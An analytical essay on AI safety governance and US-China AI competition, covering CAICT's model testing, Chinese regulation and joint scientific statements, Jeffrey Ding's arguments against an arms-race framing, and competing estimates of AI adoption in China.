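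CAICT also reports results that are less flattering to Chinese developers, which makes it more credible. All 15 models in its hallucination test hallucinated in more than 10 percent of their answers, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. One Chinese reasoning model from 2025 had its rate of harmful content rise by 200 percent when testers tried to lure it into producing some. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group also found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive categories". CAICT called this a content security risk, and here *anquan* seems to have more to do with controlling information than with controlling AI.

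The benchmark has since moved closer to what Western researchers mean by safety. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, adds frontier risks, the severe dangers posed by the most capable models. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The programme also covers smartphones and AI agents.

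### Rules, promises and joint statements

In its 2017 plan, the State Council promised the first AI laws, ethical norms and ways to assess AI security by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030. China has broadly met the first deadline. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse, who founded and runs Concordia AI, discusses rules that require companies to test models before release and label AI-generated content. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has set up an AI safety working group. According to China AI News Digest (2026), the Cyberspace Administration issued guidelines on AI ethics and safety in April 2026 and began a four-month campaign against abuses of AI applications.

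The rules are weaker on frontier risks, which come from the most advanced models. ChinAI cites an interview about regulating these models with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing. The rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. They rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government in time.

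The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government, and lists Fu Ying among its influential figures. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

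At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers from around the world agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. Chinese companies have also made similar commitments domestically, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab did more, publishing a framework for frontier risks and results from its own tests in July 2025.

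Since Ding collected his figures, discussion of AI safety in China has grown most among scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese researchers including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, signed a statement with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It set out red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Many of the same people met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it. The one Chinese affiliation at Asilomar would now understate the contact between Chinese and Western researchers. But the Chinese signatories came largely from universities and research institutes, and the statements are not binding.

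### Does the discussion reach the laboratories?

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects warnings from prominent scientists such as Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. Most of the warnings come from Chinese platforms, and many are from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English. This is good evidence against the sceptical view that Chinese talk of safety is a show for foreigners. State media now carry similar warnings. In February 2026, an opinion writer in China Daily argued that developers should not lower safety guardrails for fear of weakening a model's capabilities.

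Sincere scientists may still have little influence. The World Internet Conference is an annual event with close ties to the Cyberspace Administration. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* observed that official accounts of the conference's main sessions in 2025 barely mentioned AI and did not address AI safety. Experts were driving the discussion of frontier risks there, and top leaders had not yet joined in. Concordia AI has no obvious reason to understate official interest, since Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng argued in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that Chinese safety work was much more advanced than outsiders appreciated.

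There is evidence for their view in the research itself. Concordia AI reviewed Chinese papers and found that evaluations had once concentrated on toxicity, bias and forbidden content, but now paid more attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse. It also found strong work on making models resistant to attack, but more limited work on understanding how the largest models work inside.

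Published papers don't show whether safety research affects companies' decisions to release models. A poor test result puts pressure on a company only if customers or regulators know about it, and CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. Companies may not take part otherwise, but anonymity prevents outsiders from checking whether either of the two high-risk coding models changed afterwards. Testing affects companies most visibly when the Cyberspace Administration can keep a product off the market, such as a chatbot that fails its content checks. For frontier risks, there is so far no public case of a Chinese company delaying or withholding a model because of a safety test.

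## Are the United States and China in an AI arms race?

A developer that believes it is racing a rival has a reason to release a model that does badly on a safety test. Wiblin asked Ding whether the United States and China would have an AI arms race in the coming decades. Ding expected them to compete over particular military uses of AI, but not on the scale of the Cold War, which he thought was a poor comparison.

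### Missiles and electricity

Ding's argument in the interview with Wiblin and Harris runs as follows:

1. The Cold War rivals could count each other's nuclear missiles, which is why Americans kept worrying about a "missile gap". Nobody can count how much AI a military has.
2. Military AI is an upgrade to a whole system, including logistics, communications and intelligence. There is no single weapon for both sides to race to build.
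3. The competition goes well beyond weapons. It is also about which country can adopt AI across its factories and other industries, and so grow faster.

Ding preferred to compare AI with electricity, as Helen Toner had in an earlier episode. He drew on Thomas Hughes's history *Networks of Power*, which treats electric power as a system of generators, transmission lines, utilities and factories. A generator on its own changed little, but factories gained when workers could run each machine at its own speed instead of linking it to a central steam engine. Wiblin saw a weakness in the comparison because software can spread much faster than power lines.

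If nobody can count military AI, each side may assume the worst about the other, and a treaty would be hard to verify. Around 1960, Americans wrongly feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union. Better counts from satellites helped to correct that mistake and later helped the two sides agree on limits. Ding said that military AI was much harder to measure than commercial AI, because most of it had never been used in a real battle. He gave good reasons to expect a different kind of race from the nuclear one, but they don't rule out a race.

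Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that Chinese officials were worried about an AI arms race. He found that most of the leadership nevertheless thought greater military use of AI was inevitable and was pursuing it aggressively. Governments can evidently join an arms race they would rather avoid if they expect others to join anyway, so correcting their misperceptions may not be enough to stop them.

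### Three beliefs about technology and nations

Ding thought that much of the talk about a race rested on techno-nationalism. He credited the term to Robert Reich, who used it to describe American policy towards Japan. Ding divided techno-nationalism into three beliefs. He found each one reasonable up to a point and gave an example of how people distort it.

- **Technology drives rivalry between states.** Commentators called China's progress a "Sputnik moment" without explaining whether the race was for a weapon, a better-run military or an industrial lead.
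- **A country needs some technological autonomy.** A modest version is to avoid relying on a single supplier of chips. But a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had proposed suspending all scientific and technical cooperation with China. Ding thought this would also hurt American companies and remove a way to build trust.
- **The nation is the unit that matters.** Kai-Fu Lee had written in *The New York Times* that countries dependent on foreign companies' AI would have to negotiate with those companies' governments. Ding objected that firms such as Google and Microsoft have their own interests in operating abroad.

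He also questioned whether a country's spending on research makes that country richer. Economists have good evidence that global innovation goes with global growth, he said, but they dispute whether the same holds for individual countries, because knowledge crosses borders so easily. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a newer example. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, so part of what looks like American success in adopting AI depends on Chinese models.

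Ding's third objection has held up less well than the others. The reported controls on DeepSeek show that a government may not treat a company as separate from the state, even if the company sees itself that way.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Wiblin worried that journalists' stories about conflict with China would start as a myth and become reality. Ding agreed that this could be "a self fulfilling prophecy", and said it was why he had spoken out against the idea of a new tech cold war. He was also sceptical of "decoupling", the supposed separation of the two countries' technology industries. He said nobody had a good way to measure it, so a writer could find one field in which ties had weakened and conclude that they had weakened in every field.

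In his talk, Ding gave examples of people using fear of China to argue for something else. This fear had motivated proposals to centralise America's 5G network. Mark Zuckerberg's leaked notes for his testimony listed competition with China as a reason not to break up Facebook.

There is now more evidence for the prophecy on both sides. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration came to organise its AI policy around keeping China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It suggests that technology leaders, investors and research organisations, including CSET and RAND, helped shape this thinking. Neither organisation had a single view, since Ding worked with CSET and later published his case against the race with RAND.

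The American response strengthened China's existing desire for autonomy. "Indigenous innovation" had been an official aim since 2006. Hao Chen, a researcher at Harvard, thinks US export controls created an acute "sense of urgency" among Chinese companies (Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, *Q&A with Hao Chen*). Domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market for AI chips rose from under 10 percent to nearly 50 percent in three years.

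### Cooperation below the headlines

Wiblin asked whether a future American government could cooperate deeply with China on AI safety. Ding replied that this was already happening, if safety was defined broadly enough. American and Chinese companies, including Chinese banks, were working together on standards for facial recognition as a replacement for passwords. They had to agree on how to balance accuracy, computing costs and security. Ding accepted that this was a long way from controlling a superintelligent system and called it a "toy example".

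Ding also cited an agreement between Siemens and the cloud business of CASIC, a Chinese state-owned company, to work together on software that connects factory machines. He used it to show cooperation that people would miss if they saw only rival nations. But Xi Jinping and Angela Merkel both attended the signing, which suggests that their governments considered it a national matter.

He also pointed to unofficial dialogues, in which experts meet without officials or with officials who attend informally. Journalists rarely cover them because polite exchanges of views are not very newsworthy. The Cold War precedent was the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met. Ding cited Matthew Evangelista, a Cornell scholar, who argues that these meetings were crucial in reducing tensions. The meetings in Beijing and Shanghai where scientists issued joint statements on AI safety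 follow the same model.

This shows that the two countries can talk, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would accept limits. Companies agree on technical standards because a shared standard helps them all sell products. A limit on dangerous AI would require each side to give up something it might want and trust that the other had done the same.

The two governments have reached one narrow agreement of this kind. They held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers the most dangerous military use of AI but includes no way to verify compliance.

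### From machine tools to a theory of power

Ding disagreed with historians who credit new industries such as electricity, chemicals and steel for the United States and Germany overtaking Britain as industrial powers in the late nineteenth century, as they often do. Germany was ahead in many of these industries, but Ding thought they took so long to spread that they probably had little effect on productivity until after 1914.

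He gave more credit to American machine tools. Turret lathes and milling machines could cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. Manufacturers used the same methods for small arms, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. The United States gained because so many of its industries adopted these methods.

Ding developed this into his 2024 book on general-purpose technologies, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he explains that these technologies have three features: they keep improving, they find uses in many industries, and their benefits depend on further inventions in those industries. Electricity, for instance, needed reorganised factories and new household appliances. The country that spreads the technology most widely therefore gains the most, even if another country invented it.

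A country's "skill infrastructure", its system of education and training, lets it do this. Ding told the Swiss bank UBS in 2026 that he looks first at how many people can do good-enough AI engineering, such as adapting an open-source model to a company's own data. He gives less weight to the brilliance of the top researchers, and looks next at how well knowledge passes between universities and firms.

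The book tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the third, the United States adopted computers across its economy more effectively than Japan did. One of its main advantages was that it could hire software engineers from all over the world, while Japan was much more closed.

The theory explains why a lead in inventions so often fails to become a lead in power. But it rests on three revolutions, which is a small sample, and the United States is the successful country in two of them. The theory also uses the nation as the unit of analysis, which Ding had warned against in 2019. The two positions are compatible if inventions cross borders more easily than schools and trained engineers do, and Ding's evidence broadly supports that.

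### Does China adopt technology slowly?

By this standard, Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China was far from being a science and technology superpower. He saw a gap between how well China invents technology and how well it adopts it. His essay on the implementation gap gives these figures:

- **Access to and use of digital technology:** China ranked 83rd in a United Nations agency's index, 67 places behind the United States.
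- **Cloud computing:** More than 85 percent of American firms used it in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate.
- **Small and medium-sized firms:** Fewer than one in ten in China had begun to use data-based predictions in their business by 2020.
- **Links between universities and companies:** From 2015 to 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers with authors from both.

Ding acknowledged exceptions, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail. He also blamed part of the gap on government censorship and rules on storing data in China, which cut small businesses off from foreign cloud services.

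The figures are limited because most are from before ChatGPT and they measure the adoption of older technologies, on the assumption that AI will follow the same path. That assumption is plausible for cloud computing, which companies often need to use AI, but a person with a phone can start using a chatbot without it.

China has also made diffusion an explicit goal. On 26 August 2025, the State Council published its plan for the AI Plus initiative. According to Sheehan in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, the plan covers six areas, including science, industry, consumption and government. Its targets are for the use of AI devices, agents and applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan does not define these percentages precisely, and Sheehan thinks the leadership set them mainly to show officials and companies what it wants.

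Sheehan had watched earlier plans work this way, with local governments spending heavily and private investors following. He doubted that it would work as well this time:

- **Public money:** Government revenue had fallen from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025.
- **Private money:** Investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about USD 25 billion in 2021 to 8.6 billion in 2024.
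- **Difficulty:** A restaurant could join a payment app easily, but a factory may have to reorganise its production to use AI.

However, he noted that the richest cities still had money and most of the technology companies. Those cities could work out the problems before other places copied them. The central government has also kept promoting AI. According to Geopolitechs' *Selling AI to 1.4 Billion People*, eight departments issued a further plan in June 2026 to get AI products to consumers.

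### What the adoption figures show

The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may be years ahead in deploying AI across ports, power grids, hospitals and factories. CSIS is more cautious because the surveys it compares contradict each other.

Newer estimates of AI use in China differ widely. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) puts the official count for June 2026 at more than half the population. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimate for early 2026 as only 16.4 percent of working-age people in China, with a warning that the Chinese data were incomplete. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the American figure at 31.3 percent. It rose to 33.0 percent in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*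 (2026).

| Source | What it measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024, in CSIS | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025, in CSIS | AI use among respondents | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025, in CSIS | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, first quarter of 2026, in The Star | Working-age people using generative AI | 16.4% | 31.3% |
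| China Internet Network Information Center, June 2026, in Xinhua | People using generative AI | Over 50% | No figure |

Microsoft's percentage implies about 160 million Chinese users of working age, less than a quarter of the official total. Age explains only part of the difference, because even if every child and pensioner in China used AI, about 270 million of the 700 million users would have to be of working age. So Microsoft's estimate is probably too low, unless the official count is badly inflated, and it's weak evidence that ordinary people in China have been slow to adopt AI.

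Use in business matters more for Ding's theory. People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) reports that over 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers used AI by June 2026. That figure leaves out small firms, where Ding expects diffusion to be hardest, and doesn't show how much the larger ones use AI. China also had more than two million factory robots in 2024, over five times the American number. But that total isn't adjusted for the size of China's huge manufacturing sector, and many industrial robots repeat fixed movements without much AI.

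Ding told UBS that he would ignore surveys in which 90 percent of businesses claim to use AI, since people interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He would instead look at job advertisements for AI engineers and at how many tokens (the small units of text that models process) each industry uses. This is sensible, though he has used surveys himself, including one in which only 7 percent of Americans used ChatGPT daily.

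Ding still thinks the United States has a "much larger margin to fail". He thinks Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models and lag in cloud computing and in digitising their records. He worries more about American policy, especially restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education. He said in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that the Trump administration's efforts to spread AI were like "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out."

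The evidence supports Ding on cloud computing and probably on small businesses, but it no longer supports a general claim that China is slow to adopt AI.

### A marathon or a sprint

Ding's theory has a more basic problem if AI can speed up its own development. Once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best ones may improve them faster, which would widen its lead. An advantage of a few months, about the size of some current estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models, could then become decisive long before a technology would normally have time to spread. AI might also spread faster than electricity did, because AI agents could do some of the work of fitting AI into a company, while people had to rewire factories themselves.

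In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 2025), Ding argues that American security officials are preparing for a sprint to AGI when they should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon". He told the South China Morning Post that the marathon would last decades and have no obvious finish line. The benefits of electricity took about four decades to appear in American productivity, and he told ChinaTalk that revolutionary technologies often needed four or five.

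History can't settle this, because electricity could not do research to improve itself, as AI might. Hao Chen answers more directly that a better model does not by itself produce robots, suppliers or trained workers. Tesla needed years of work in its factories to mass-produce competitive cars, however good its self-driving software was. This argument is strong for manufacturing but weaker for cyberattacks or weapons design, where a country could use a superior model without first changing its whole economy.

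It also isn't clear that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not trying to achieve AGI. The Chinese computer scientist Gong Ke pointed out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* that the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI. Sheehan could not rule out that this was a smokescreen, but thought such a large public effort probably reflected the leadership's real priorities. War on the Rocks found little public evidence that the Chinese state treats an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. The government's position could change quickly, as Chinese policy did after ChatGPT.

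The choice between these views affects how much each country should spend on safety. In a sprint, a government might accept the risk of an accident to finish first. Ding has recently begun to study AI accidents because he thinks they could decide who wins the marathon. He compares AI with nuclear power, where more careful regulation in some countries might have led to wider use in the long run. He told UBS that a single serious failure could set back AI adoption by years.
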